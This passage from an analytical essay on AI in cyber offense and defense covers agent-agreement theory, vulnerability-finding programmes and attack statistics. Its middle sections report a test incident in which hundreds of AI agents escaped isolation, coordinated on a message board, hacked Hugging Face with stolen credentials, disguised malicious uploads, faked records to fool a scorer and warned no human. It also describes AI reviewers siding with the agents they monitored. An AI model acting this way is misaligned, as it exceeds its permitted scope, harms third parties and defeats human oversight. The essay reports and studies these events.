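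Cost is the main problem for defences that people must install beforehand. The owner of an office building pays for its air filters, but much of the benefit goes to people its workers would otherwise have infected elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues expect such spillovers to cause underinvestment. They report that the UK AI Security Institute has offered up to £4 million in grants for protecting society's essential systems, and that the OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to causes including AI resilience. By comparison, private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024 alone.

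## Harmful agents among many others: experiments and the Hugging Face incident

Defence would take fewer resources if ordinary AI agents restrained harmful ones in the course of their work. Zuckerberg's hope that many agents with different owners will balance one another depends on something like this. The well-behaved agents would have to notice that another agent was doing harm, agree on a response and carry it out. Computer scientists worked on the problem of agreement decades before today's AI agents existed.

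### Four generals and a traitor

In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease asked how computers can agree when some are faulty and may send different messages to different computers. They imagined generals camped around a city, some of them traitors, who can communicate only by messenger.

Suppose a commander sends an order to three lieutenants, and one of the four is a traitor. Each lieutenant is supposed to tell the other two which order he received, then follow the majority of the three versions he has heard.

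- If the traitor is a lieutenant, the loyal commander might order everyone to attack. Each loyal lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander and from the other loyal lieutenant, so the traitor's lie makes no difference.
- If the traitor is the commander, he might tell two lieutenants to attack and one to retreat. The lieutenants report this honestly, so all three count two votes for attacking and one for retreating, and they attack together.

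A commander and two lieutenants can't do this. If a loyal lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander and the other lieutenant claims the order was to retreat, one of them is lying, but he can't tell which.

In general, a group needs at least 3*m* + 1 members to cope with *m* traitors, so more than two-thirds must be reliable. A group of 100 can cope with 33 traitors but not 34. Signed orders remove this limit if nobody can forge a signature, because a lieutenant can then prove what the commander told him.

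However, the loyal lieutenants can agree without being in control. In the second case they act together, but the traitor still gets them to attack. As with Bitcoin's majority rule, the reliable participants must also all follow a procedure that somebody worked out in advance.

The theorem also takes the number of traitors as given. But copies of one model can all be faulty at once, like laboratories that use the same flawed method, and no procedure for reaching agreement works in that case.

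### Teams with one faulty agent

In 2024, Jen-tse Huang and colleagues tested how a faulty member affects small teams of language-model agents. They introduced errors while the teams worked on tasks such as programming and mathematics. Teams in which one agent directed two others, who could also talk to each other, lost 5.5% of their performance, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% for teams organised in two other ways. Letting agents challenge one another's work, or adding an inspector to review their messages, helped recover up to 96.4% of the errors.

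In *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025), Ohav Barbi, Ori Yoran and Mor Geva monitored agents for signs that one was about to make a mistake, and intervened before it could mislead the rest. This also improved the teams' results.

These experiments show that agents can catch one another's errors when they share a task and most of them are doing it properly. The experiments are weaker evidence about an agent that is trying to do harm, particularly if it directs the others. In larger groups, harmful instructions can also spread through the messages agents exchange.

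An inspector is also much less useful if it has the same faults as the agents it inspects. Suppose it catches 90% of the errors peculiar to one agent but none of the errors it would make itself. If half of all errors are ones it would make itself, it catches only 45% of the total.

### An attack that nobody ordered

In July 2026, a much larger group of agents formed by accident. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through a specific flaw. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another. About 700 then took part in the attack on the model-hosting company Hugging Face.

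OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Two were from METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), though OpenAI could remove confidential details.

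ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible, because the specified flaw doesn't allow a break-in. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to trick the program that would score them, and many hoped to find information about it at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the systems that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models or datasets.

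This was misalignment, since the agents were instructed to use only the specified flaw. The computing power belonged to a company that was testing its models to make them safer, so anyone counting resources beforehand would have put it on the benevolent side.

### What the other 500 did

If 700 of 1,200 agents attacked, about 500 did not. The investigators' figures suggest that most of those 500 were absent rather than objecting, though the investigators give no full breakdown of what the 500 did.

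Of the agents on the message board, 533 had been there for at least four hours when the attack began. More than 90% of them joined in, so at most 53 did not. The other 450 or so agents that didn't join must have left earlier, or arrived shortly before the attack or after it began. Agents that arrived at the height of the attack usually joined quickly, so many of the 450 had probably stopped running before it started or arrived after it had died down.

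Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused completely after concluding that another agent's uploads to Hugging Face were malicious and that it should stay away. There may have been more refusals, because the search for agents' ethical reasoning covered only 10 to 30 transcripts. Another agent decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials.

In one case, an objection from another agent worked. An agent had gained access to an email account and considered writing to a researcher to ask for a private dataset. It asked the other agents for consent and dropped the idea when one of them vetoed it as social engineering. Judging by its name, the objector had also found the first working Hugging Face credentials, so it could apply an ethical rule to one step of an attack it was helping to carry out.

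No agent warned a human. An automated search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered doing so. Some reasoned that it wasn't their task, and others that they had no way to reach anyone, though they didn't look for one. One agent that came across a private key called for urgent containment, but it posted this on the message board.

A group of 700 would normally struggle to keep a secret. If each attacker had had an independent 1% chance of warning someone, the chance that none would warn anyone would have been about 0.1%. Either each agent's chance was far lower than 1%, or the agents' decisions were closely linked.

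Tens of thousands of other agents in the tests apparently never used the message board, so most of OpenAI's agents had no part in the attack. They did nothing to stop it either, presumably because they didn't know about it. Even if most AI systems are benevolent, as LeCun expects, there could still be nobody in a position to intervene.

### Why so many joined

The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90% after one of them showed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

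Most of the agents had the same reason to attack before anyone put pressure on them, so imitation probably wasn't the main cause. The investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scoring program, 25 as following an assignment from another agent and 21 as wanting to help their peers. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators didn't check the results closely.

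The agents' willingness to help one another made the attack more effective. They freely shared stolen credentials and new techniques, often with no benefit to their own tasks. Some agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail. One hesitated to give up its remaining budget, but seems to have gone ahead after receiving a message that the results would save hundreds of others. People generally want AI agents to cooperate, and one OpenAI researcher said that these agents had learned to do so in training.

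The agents also had some of the organisation that helped the small teams in Huang's experiments. Coordinators divided up the work, and others could tell them to stop, but these coordinators were helping to run the attack. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began to sign their messages. At least 19 agents sent 429 signed messages that day. The signatures helped the attackers coordinate, much as signatures help loyal generals agree despite traitors.

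No voting procedure would have restrained this group, because the two-thirds rule requires at least 356 of the 533 participants to be reliable, and at most 53 had stayed out of the attack.

### Shared models and shared mistakes

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one unreleased research model, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. The investigators noticed that agents often understood each other's cryptic messages immediately, perhaps because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. This fits Hubinger's expectation that similar systems would cooperate easily.

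They also had a similar history. OpenAI reports that the research model was in training while agents were already using an improvised message board and getting unauthorised access to the internet. Hundreds of copies therefore started with whatever habits the model had picked up then.

The agents' clearest shared mistake was to believe, having read the ExploitGym paper, that the scoring program would examine their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI hadn't turned on any such check. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task, and they could have submitted their answers and received full marks. Instead, they spent days trying to get around the supposed check, and that effort led to the attack.

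The agents were better at correcting other mistakes. When their computers began to restart unexpectedly, some agents blamed a shortage of memory, but dropped the idea after others reported restarts when memory wasn't short. Another agent predicted the time of the next restarts from very little evidence, and others quickly refuted the prediction. The agents had plenty of observations of the restarts to compare, but much less evidence about the scorer, because an agent stopped running once it had submitted its answer.

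Mutual checking therefore corrected factual errors that hindered the group, as it did in the small teams, but it did little about the decision to attack, which most of the group thought useful.

The agents shared a model, a training history, a type of task and a message board. Any of these could explain why so many made the same choice, and we can't tell from one incident which did. Statistically, 533 copies in the same situation are closer to one observation than to 533 independent ones. Testing the same agents without the message board would show how much they influenced one another.

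We can also learn little from the incident about a population of models from different developers. There is weak evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol and the research model behaved differently. Sol accounted for 122 of the 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI found by searching for users of the message board. If 5% of the 700 attackers were copies of Sol, about 29% of its copies on the board joined the attack, compared with about 62% of the research model's. But these figures are rounded, and the two models may have run at different times or with different budgets.

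The conditions were also unusual. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full abilities. The investigators think the filters would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions. Nobody had assigned any of the agents to guard against the others. A fairer test of the claim would put agents from several developers together, assign some to watch for harm, and give those agents a way to alert a person.

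### Copies investigating copies

The investigation itself shows some difficulties of having AI watch AI. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They estimate they used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free.

Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one transcript, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The first reviewer didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewer thought the first might have made the submission sound too worrying, since the other agents on the message board had approved it. The investigators found no sign that Sol was lying to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed if it had been.

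At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, also contained entries that the agents had faked, apparently as small tests of a way to fool the scorer. A monitor that relies on such records could miss an attack even if its judgement is sound.

The investigators say they couldn't have done a similar investigation as quickly without AI. But the evidence weakens the idea that a company can make its agents safe by having more copies of the same model watch them.

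### How Hugging Face found the attack

The best evidence for defensive AI comes from the victim, Hugging Face. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses a language model to separate real warnings from routine activity in its security data. This system combined several signals and flagged the break-in. Hugging Face doesn't name the model.

Hugging Face then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents reconstructed the timeline, identified the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

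Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the data was full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a later account in which the company says that open-weight models, especially GLM-5.2, helped it decipher most of the attackers' encrypted code. OpenAI's safeguards also blocked the outside investigators, and OpenAI then gave them a version of Sol without the hacking filters.

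Hugging Face's account confirms the report in The Indian Express and supports Zuckerberg's view that defenders need open models too. But the company credits GLM-5.2 with helping it understand the attack, not with detecting or stopping it. It also says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

The incident fits less well with Zuckerberg's expectation that defenders will have more compute than attackers and models at least as good. The attackers were running on OpenAI's computers and mostly used a model unavailable outside OpenAI. Hugging Face, a much smaller company, still detected them and shut them out. That is encouraging for defenders with fewer resources, but the incident isn't an example of defenders using greater resources to stop an attack.

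Defensive AI didn't end the attack by itself either. The agents first read files on a Hugging Face server early on Saturday 11 July, and the company cut off their access on Monday. By then the attack had faded, because a large share of the agents, including all 11 identified as its main coordinators, had suddenly stopped running early on Sunday. The investigators don't know why they stopped. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

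OpenAI took longer to notice, even though it had far more information about its own agents. It detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

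More computing power wouldn't have solved that problem. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, an OpenAI security tool raised an alarm about agents in an earlier ExploitGym run. Staff investigated and found the agents were using an improvised message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the test.

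## Attacks and repairs in the field, 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's staff had a warning but let the test continue. Software developers now receive thousands of warnings, because AI finds flaws in their code faster than people can repair them. Two programmes, Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, give vetted defenders hacking models that the public can't use. These programmes are the closest thing so far to a real trial of giving defenders a head start.

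### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it hadn't released to the public. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Project Glasswing to Use AI to Fix Software Bugs With AI*, the launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic promised more than 40 other organisations up to $100 million of free use. In June, the company extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

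The model found flaws that years of testing had missed. One flaw, in the widely used video-processing program FFmpeg, was 16 years old. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting it. Finding it probably required a better tool rather than more runs of the same ones.

By May, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several told Anthropic they were finding flaws over ten times as fast as before. The update does not include a total of flaws fixed.

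Anthropic publishes more about its own search of open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November.

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Claude found a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| An outside security firm checked it | 6,376 |
| The firm confirmed it | 6,009 |
| Anthropic or the firm reported it to the maintainers | 5,087 |
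| The maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| The maintainers released a patch | 629 |

The maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them, and less than 2% of everything Claude had found. Since April they had released about 90 patches a month on average. At that rate, the other 4,458 reports would take about four years to clear. The pace may increase, since many of the reports are recent. Some reports will turn out not to need a patch, and more than 3,000 went to the maintainers without an outside check.

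Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck is much more critical in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He found only 217 fixes, because he counted the flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings to its total and 15 fixes to the ledger. The security expert Bruce Schneier raised similar doubts in May in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*. He complained that Anthropic wouldn't release the details and rejected the idea that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do.

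Garrity also questioned whether the findings are real. The outside firms confirmed 94% of those they checked, but the maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 reports they had assessed or published. Both figures could be right, because the outside firms count a genuine bug as valid even if the maintainers see no security reason to fix it, and Anthropic's newer scanning service leaves the checking to maintainers. A false report can take a volunteer as much time as a real one.

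About 23% of the findings in the ledger are duplicates. Garrity thinks this is because other people find and fix the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. If so, defenders using different tools often find the same flaws, and attackers probably do too. Leaving a flaw unfixed for months is then much more dangerous than it would be if only Anthropic could have found it.

Of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that Garrity traced to Anthropic, attackers are known to have exploited two. One was in the publishing software Ghost and let anyone read a website's database without logging in. Garrity takes the low number as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the number would also be low if the programme had worked and defenders had repaired the other flaws before attackers noticed them, so the count alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

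### Daybreak

OpenAI's programme has two levels of access. According to *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge* (Shivam, 2026), Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general models for tasks such as reviewing code, while Daybreak Red provides models OpenAI trained specifically for hacking. SecurityBrief UK reports that OpenAI has access agreements with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU institutions.

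In OpenAI's test of high-risk requests, such as getting around a login, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%, while the general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2% through Daybreak Blue and 1.5% with its standard safeguards. Some security researchers say these limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who strip the safeguards from open-weight models, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026).

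In November 2026, OpenAI gave selected Red customers a stronger model, GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI's researchers had used the model to write working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, the software that runs most of the world's servers. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. The search cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per exploit. That is cheap for a company that wants to protect millions of servers, but a criminal with an equally good model could afford a few exploits too.

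Reports disagree about how many of the flaws developers have fixed. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, says developers have patched them all. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) says OpenAI sent the maintainers 304 critical findings with suggested patches, and that other fixes were still in progress. IBTimes Australia adds that there has been little independent verification.

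Companies seem to repair their own code faster than volunteers repair open-source code. Anthropic reported in May that customers had used one of its public models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Quartz (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its Codex Security tool helped fix more than 3,000 serious flaws. Both companies sell these tools, but Anthropic's explanation for the faster repairs is plausible. A company can change its own code as soon as it finds a flaw, while an outsider has to persuade a busy volunteer to do it.

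### Whether a program runs out of flaws

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defenders win once they have found most of a program's flaws. The Firefox browser is a small test of this. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 22 flaws in one version and Mythos Preview to find 271 in a later one. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, wrote that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively", according to TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive'*.

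Several months later, GPT-6 Cyber found another 81 flaws that Mozilla rated as highly severe. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) quotes a Mozilla engineer who says developers had already hardened the browser with several generations of leading models. Firefox therefore still had serious flaws after the earlier searches, although each search left fewer for attackers.

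If every new model can find flaws that the last one couldn't, Holley's hope depends on defenders searching again with each new model before attackers get one as good. Mozilla has the staff and the access to do this, but a project with two volunteers may have neither.

### What the attack counts can show

Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (The Record, 22 September 2026) that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. This is encouraging and consistent with defenders using their lead time well. It is also consistent with a delay, since criminals may need months to adopt new tools and victims may need months to notice attacks.

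By contrast, Google counted more than 20 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, up from about eight a month a year earlier. If attackers exploited each zero-day independently, at an average of eight a month, a month with more than 20 would occur less than once in 1,000 months, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But one campaign can use several flaws at once, which makes months with high counts more common.

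Google counted more unknown flaws used in attacks, but its figure doesn't show that AI found them. Part of the increase may come from better detection, since defenders have better tools for noticing such attacks, and a company that searches its code with AI may discover a flaw that intruders have been using for years. The figure also counts flaws rather than attacks, and attackers can use one flaw against a single diplomat or against 10,000 companies.

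The security company CrowdStrike has published several figures, each measuring something different.

- In February 2026, it said that AI-enabled attacks had nearly doubled in a year, according to Palmer (2026), in *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike*.
- In August, CrowdStrike (2026) said that suspicious events triggered by AI agents were growing 2.5 times as fast as those triggered by people.
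- For the second half of the year, it reported a nearly threefold rise in intrusions that AI agents had probably carried out.
- In December, its chief executive said that almost half of the attacks it tracks were AI-assisted, as reported by Thoelcke (2026), in *Almost Half of the Cyberattacks CrowdStrike Tracks Are Now AI-Assisted*.

The August figure counts leads for investigators, not confirmed attacks, and some of the agents may have been a customer's own assistants doing something unusual. The threefold rise comes closest to measuring attacks by AI, but it depends on CrowdStrike's judgement that an agent was probably responsible, and the total could still be small if it started small. "AI-assisted" could cover anything from a program that runs the whole attack to a criminal who asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in an email.

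These figures don't measure how many attacks would have happened without AI. If every attacker started using AI, the share of AI-assisted attacks would rise to 100% even if the number of attacks stayed the same. CrowdStrike also sees mainly attacks on its own customers, and it profits when companies worry about AI.

Speed isn't proof of AI either. Nicole's *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said that AI-driven attackers complete whole intrusions in minutes and that the company had tracked 26 in 30 days. But MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) points out that the WannaCry ransomware spread by itself to an estimated 3 to 16 million computers, long before today's AI agents existed.

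Still, these figures make it hard to treat the calm in September as lasting. By December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was describing a "major step change" in AI's ability to attack, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

### One operator and $5,000

A single case illustrates the cost of attack better than any of the totals. Reuters reported that one operator used about $5,000 worth of AI to attack more than 1,200 sites and breach more than 100 companies. That is about $4 per site attacked and at most $50 per company breached.

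Suppose each site's owner could have kept this operator out with $500 of extra work. Securing all 1,200 sites would have cost $600,000, so *k*, the ratio of defence costs to attack costs, would be 120. Securing only the sites that were going to be breached would have cost much less, but nobody knew which ones those were. If the sites had shared a weakness that one developer could patch for $5,000, *k* would have been 1.

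The $5,000 leaves out the operator's time, skills and other equipment, and one case can't show how many of the companies the operator could have breached with ordinary hacking tools. WannaCry reached far more computers, but it relied on one flaw that they all shared, whereas an AI agent can try something different at each site. Still, the case shows that the cost of AI no longer prevents one person from attacking on this scale. The world's largest companies hold most of the compute, but that made no difference to whether the operator could afford the AI, because $5,000 would have kept one H100 running for less than four months.

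### From a patch to a protected computer

A patch does nothing until someone installs it. The available figures describe different parts of the race between repair and attack.

| What happens | Time |
|---|---|
| Maintainers patch a serious open-source flaw that Mythos Preview found | Two weeks on average |
| British businesses install updates | 32% have a policy of doing so within two weeks |
| Attackers use exploit code that someone has published | Within 48 hours in 88% of the exploitation CrowdStrike observed |
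| Open-weight models match the best closed ones on cyber tasks | Four to seven months |

In theory, defenders have plenty of time. If a developer takes two weeks to write a patch and a customer takes two more weeks to install it, the customer is safe from the flaw after a month, long before attackers get an open-weight model that could have found it.

Most flaws aren't patched that fast. The two-week average presumably covers only flaws that have been patched. In May, that was 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly so they could catch up.

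If open-weight models were four to seven months behind, an equally good one would have arrived between early August and early November, counting from Glasswing's launch. On 2 November, when that lead time would have been nearly over, maintainers had patched only 12% of the open-source flaws in Anthropic's reports. Attackers may not have had such a model by then, because the gap is an estimate based on other models and Anthropic itself expected many rivals to need 6 to 12 months. But attackers with stolen access to a leading model may not have to wait for an open-weight one.

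Releasing a patch can also end the lead time for that flaw, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program, see what changed and attack everyone who hasn't updated. CrowdStrike's 48-hour figure shows how quickly they can move once exploit code is public. But it covers only the flaws that attackers chose to exploit, and it can't show how much of that speed comes from AI, since copying published code doesn't require AI.

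Similarly, in October 2026, security firms used AI to find flaws in software written in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and attackers then tried to exploit the flaws on a large scale. Websites had been running with these flaws for a long time without much harm. The discovery made sites safer if their owners updated quickly, but gave attackers a new way into the rest. The number of attempts doesn't show how many succeeded, or how many there would have been if attackers had found the flaws first.

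In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defenders fix whatever flaws they find. That assumption fails in the PHP case, because the people who found the flaws weren't the ones who had to install the fixes. More compute would have helped the security firms find more flaws, but it wouldn't have updated any websites.

### Organisations with old systems and few staff

Installing a patch is often difficult. A hospital, for example, has to check that the new version works with its other software, find a time when it can restart the system and have someone available in case the patch fails. IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026) describes a memo from the nonprofit Cloud Security Alliance, which expects security teams to be overwhelmed in the near term. The Alliance warns that companies designed their patching routines for far fewer flaws than AI is finding.

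Some equipment can't be patched at all. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that the energy sector has many old systems that nobody meant to connect to the internet. In a laboratory model of a power plant, GPT-6 Cyber found two previously unknown flaws in software for managing the relays that protect the grid. A power company that learns of such a flaw may have to choose between leaving it open and shutting down equipment that people depend on.

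Many organisations neglect basic security. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which 40% of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in, and 19% had given any staff cybersecurity training in the past year. They argue that this neglect used to be almost rational. There were more vulnerable companies than skilled criminals to attack them, so a company could spend little on security and probably not be attacked.

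AI can make more attacks profitable by lowering their cost. Suppose an attack on a small company has a 10% chance of earning $2,000, so it is worth $200 on average. A criminal who would have to pay $1,000 for skilled labour will leave the company alone. If AI can do the work for $5, the attack becomes profitable, even though the company's defences haven't changed.

Murphy and Stone's argument may also help explain why the number of attacks held steady while patching reached a record. If attackers were short of staff rather than flaws to exploit, finding and fixing thousands more flaws would have had little immediate effect on how much they could do. Cheaper labour would have a much larger effect, and the $5,000 campaign suggests that labour is getting cheaper.

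They expect neglected companies to invest more, but probably only after substantial damage. The risk of arrest should deter some of the new attackers, as it has in the past. But police often identify attackers by their habits, such as how they write exploits, and attackers who have an AI write their exploits may reveal fewer of these habits.

AI companies have begun to offer these organisations help. OpenAI has a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with few resources. It is also running a pilot to support defenders of water systems, public hospitals, schools and local governments. Its partners have put its cyber models into more than 35 products and services. OpenAI says its Patch the Planet project helps more than 30 open-source projects turn findings into fixes.

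These programmes address the right problem, but it is unclear how much compute goes into them. An OpenAI researcher has said that the company now devotes "a significant amount" of its most advanced computing to finding and patching open-source flaws free of charge, but gave no figure. Subsidised access to a model also does not pay for staff, such as the person who has to restart a hospital's servers at night.

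### Chismon's argument

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks defenders can't solve this just by using AI as freely as attackers do. His NCSC post *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that all offensive problems are technical and all defensive problems are political. An attacker has to work out, for example, how to exploit a flaw or avoid detection, and can give those problems to an AI.

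As Martin explains, Chismon has two main reasons. An attacker's AI gets clear feedback, because an exploit either works or it doesn't. Defence often gets no such feedback. If nobody breaks into a company this month, its new firewall rule may have stopped an attack, or nobody may have tried.

His other reason is that defenders work on live systems. An attacker who fails usually loses little and can try again, but a defensive AI that installs a bad patch can cut off a company's remote workers or stop its sales. Chismon wrote that some board members would see little difference between such an outage and an attack, "except that the board can’t shout at an attacker over the phone". A person therefore has to approve each action and answer for it.

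The experiments support him on both points. In the fifteen-minute matches, defending agents often broke services they were supposed to protect. Simbian said AI struggled to find intruders in computer records because it lacked clear feedback.

If Chismon is right, extra compute has less value for defenders than for attackers, at least on live systems. An attacker can run 100 agents at once, but a defender with 10,000 may still have to send the agents' suggestions to three people for approval. If each person can assess 20 suggestions a day, the company can act on at most 60 a day, however many agents it runs.

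He proposes that defenders judge each automatic action by its reach, its impact, how critical the system is, how predictable the result is and whether someone can reverse it, rather than avoid AI. Using AI to summarise threats for an analyst carries little risk, but letting it rewrite firewall rules across a hospital carries a lot. He wants organisations to keep improving their security in the traditional way until researchers find ways to make the riskier actions safe.

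### Replies to Chismon

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied that attackers can't let their agents run freely either, because an agent that scans the wrong target or leaves evidence can get its operator arrested (Global Security Mag, *"AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders", UK official warns*). A defender whose AI breaks the remote-access system may face discipline or a lawsuit, but not usually arrest. Krell recommended approving certain reversible actions in advance so that an AI could take them immediately.

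His point about arrest is strongest against criminals the police can reach, and has little force against a state's hackers or criminals in countries that won't extradite them. Approving suggestions in advance could considerably reduce the bottleneck. If 90% of the suggestions in the example above were safe enough to approve as a class, the three people could keep up with 600 suggestions a day instead of 60.

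Shared patches avoid much of Chismon's problem, because the developer does the difficult work once. When Mozilla repairs Firefox, its engineers can run the old exploit against the new version and see that it fails, a clear signal that defenders usually lack. They can also test the browser before sending the fix to millions of users. Each user still takes a small risk that the update will break something, but nobody has to find the flaw again. Shared patches work well for browsers and phones, but less well for software that a company wrote for itself, since nobody else will patch it.

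Developers can also remove flaws before they release a program. Anthropic reports that many Glasswing partners now use Mythos Preview to check new code before release. Chismon's objection hardly applies there, because a program nobody uses yet can't cause an outage. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that he accepts this kind of testing as a way to use attackers' techniques with little risk to the business.

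A more ambitious idea is to rewrite old programs in memory-safe languages, which prevent common mistakes such as writing data outside the space set aside for it. The benefit could be large, because roughly two-thirds of the flaws on Anthropic's dashboard that have public catalogue entries are memory errors. Even an attacker with better AI can't exploit mistakes that the language rules out, so rewriting would be one of the few defences that stay effective as attackers improve. But the remaining third includes faulty login checks and weak encryption, which a programmer can write in any language. Rewriting a program can also introduce new mistakes, and old industrial equipment may not be able to run the new version.

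In formal verification, a developer states exactly what a program must never do, then proves mathematically that it never does it. AI could make such proofs take much less work. Chismon wants research on a related use of AI, identifying every network connection that a program could ever make. A defender could then automatically block all the others without breaking the program.

Murphy and Stone accept that verification may help well-equipped companies, but doubt that most companies are well equipped. A proof also covers only what the developer thought to specify. It can't stop an employee from giving a password to a convincing caller or reusing one that has leaked. When AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, most got in by basic means, including exposed login details.

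## The historical record of superior resources

The attacks of 2025 and 2026 cover too short a period to show how often the side with more resources keeps control in the long run. Wars offer a much longer record, and political scientists have counted how often the stronger side won.

### Strong and weak sides in war

The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, studied wars since 1800 in which one side was at least five times as strong as the other. He measured strength by multiplying a side's population by the size of its armed forces, and he halved the stronger side's figure before comparing the two because great powers usually have commitments elsewhere.

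Because the measure multiplies population by troops, the gap could be smaller than it sounds. A country with 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers as its opponent just qualifies. In the Vietnam War, the United States had about ten times North Vietnam's population and ten times its troops, so it was about 50 times as strong by this measure.

In a later book, also called *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft counted 200 such wars up to 2003. The strong side won 71.5% of them, but its success rate fell steadily.

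| Period | Wars | Strong side won |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% |

The fall is too large to be chance, but part of it may come from the counting rules. In the article, Arreguín-Toft counted stalemates and ongoing wars as defeats for the strong side, and ongoing wars are bound to be recent.

He explains the results by strategy. A direct approach tries to destroy the opponent's ability to fight, usually by defeating its army. An indirect approach tries to destroy its will to fight, as guerrillas do when they avoid battle and inflict losses until the other side gives up. When both sides used the same approach, the strong side won 76% of the time. When they used opposite approaches, the weak side won 63% of the time, and the wars lasted almost five years on average, compared with less than three when the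 approaches were the same.

Both patterns appeared in Vietnam. American forces were overwhelmingly successful in pitched battles against North Vietnam's regular troops. North Vietnam's leaders studied those defeats and moved more resources into the guerrilla war in the South, where American firepower was much less useful.

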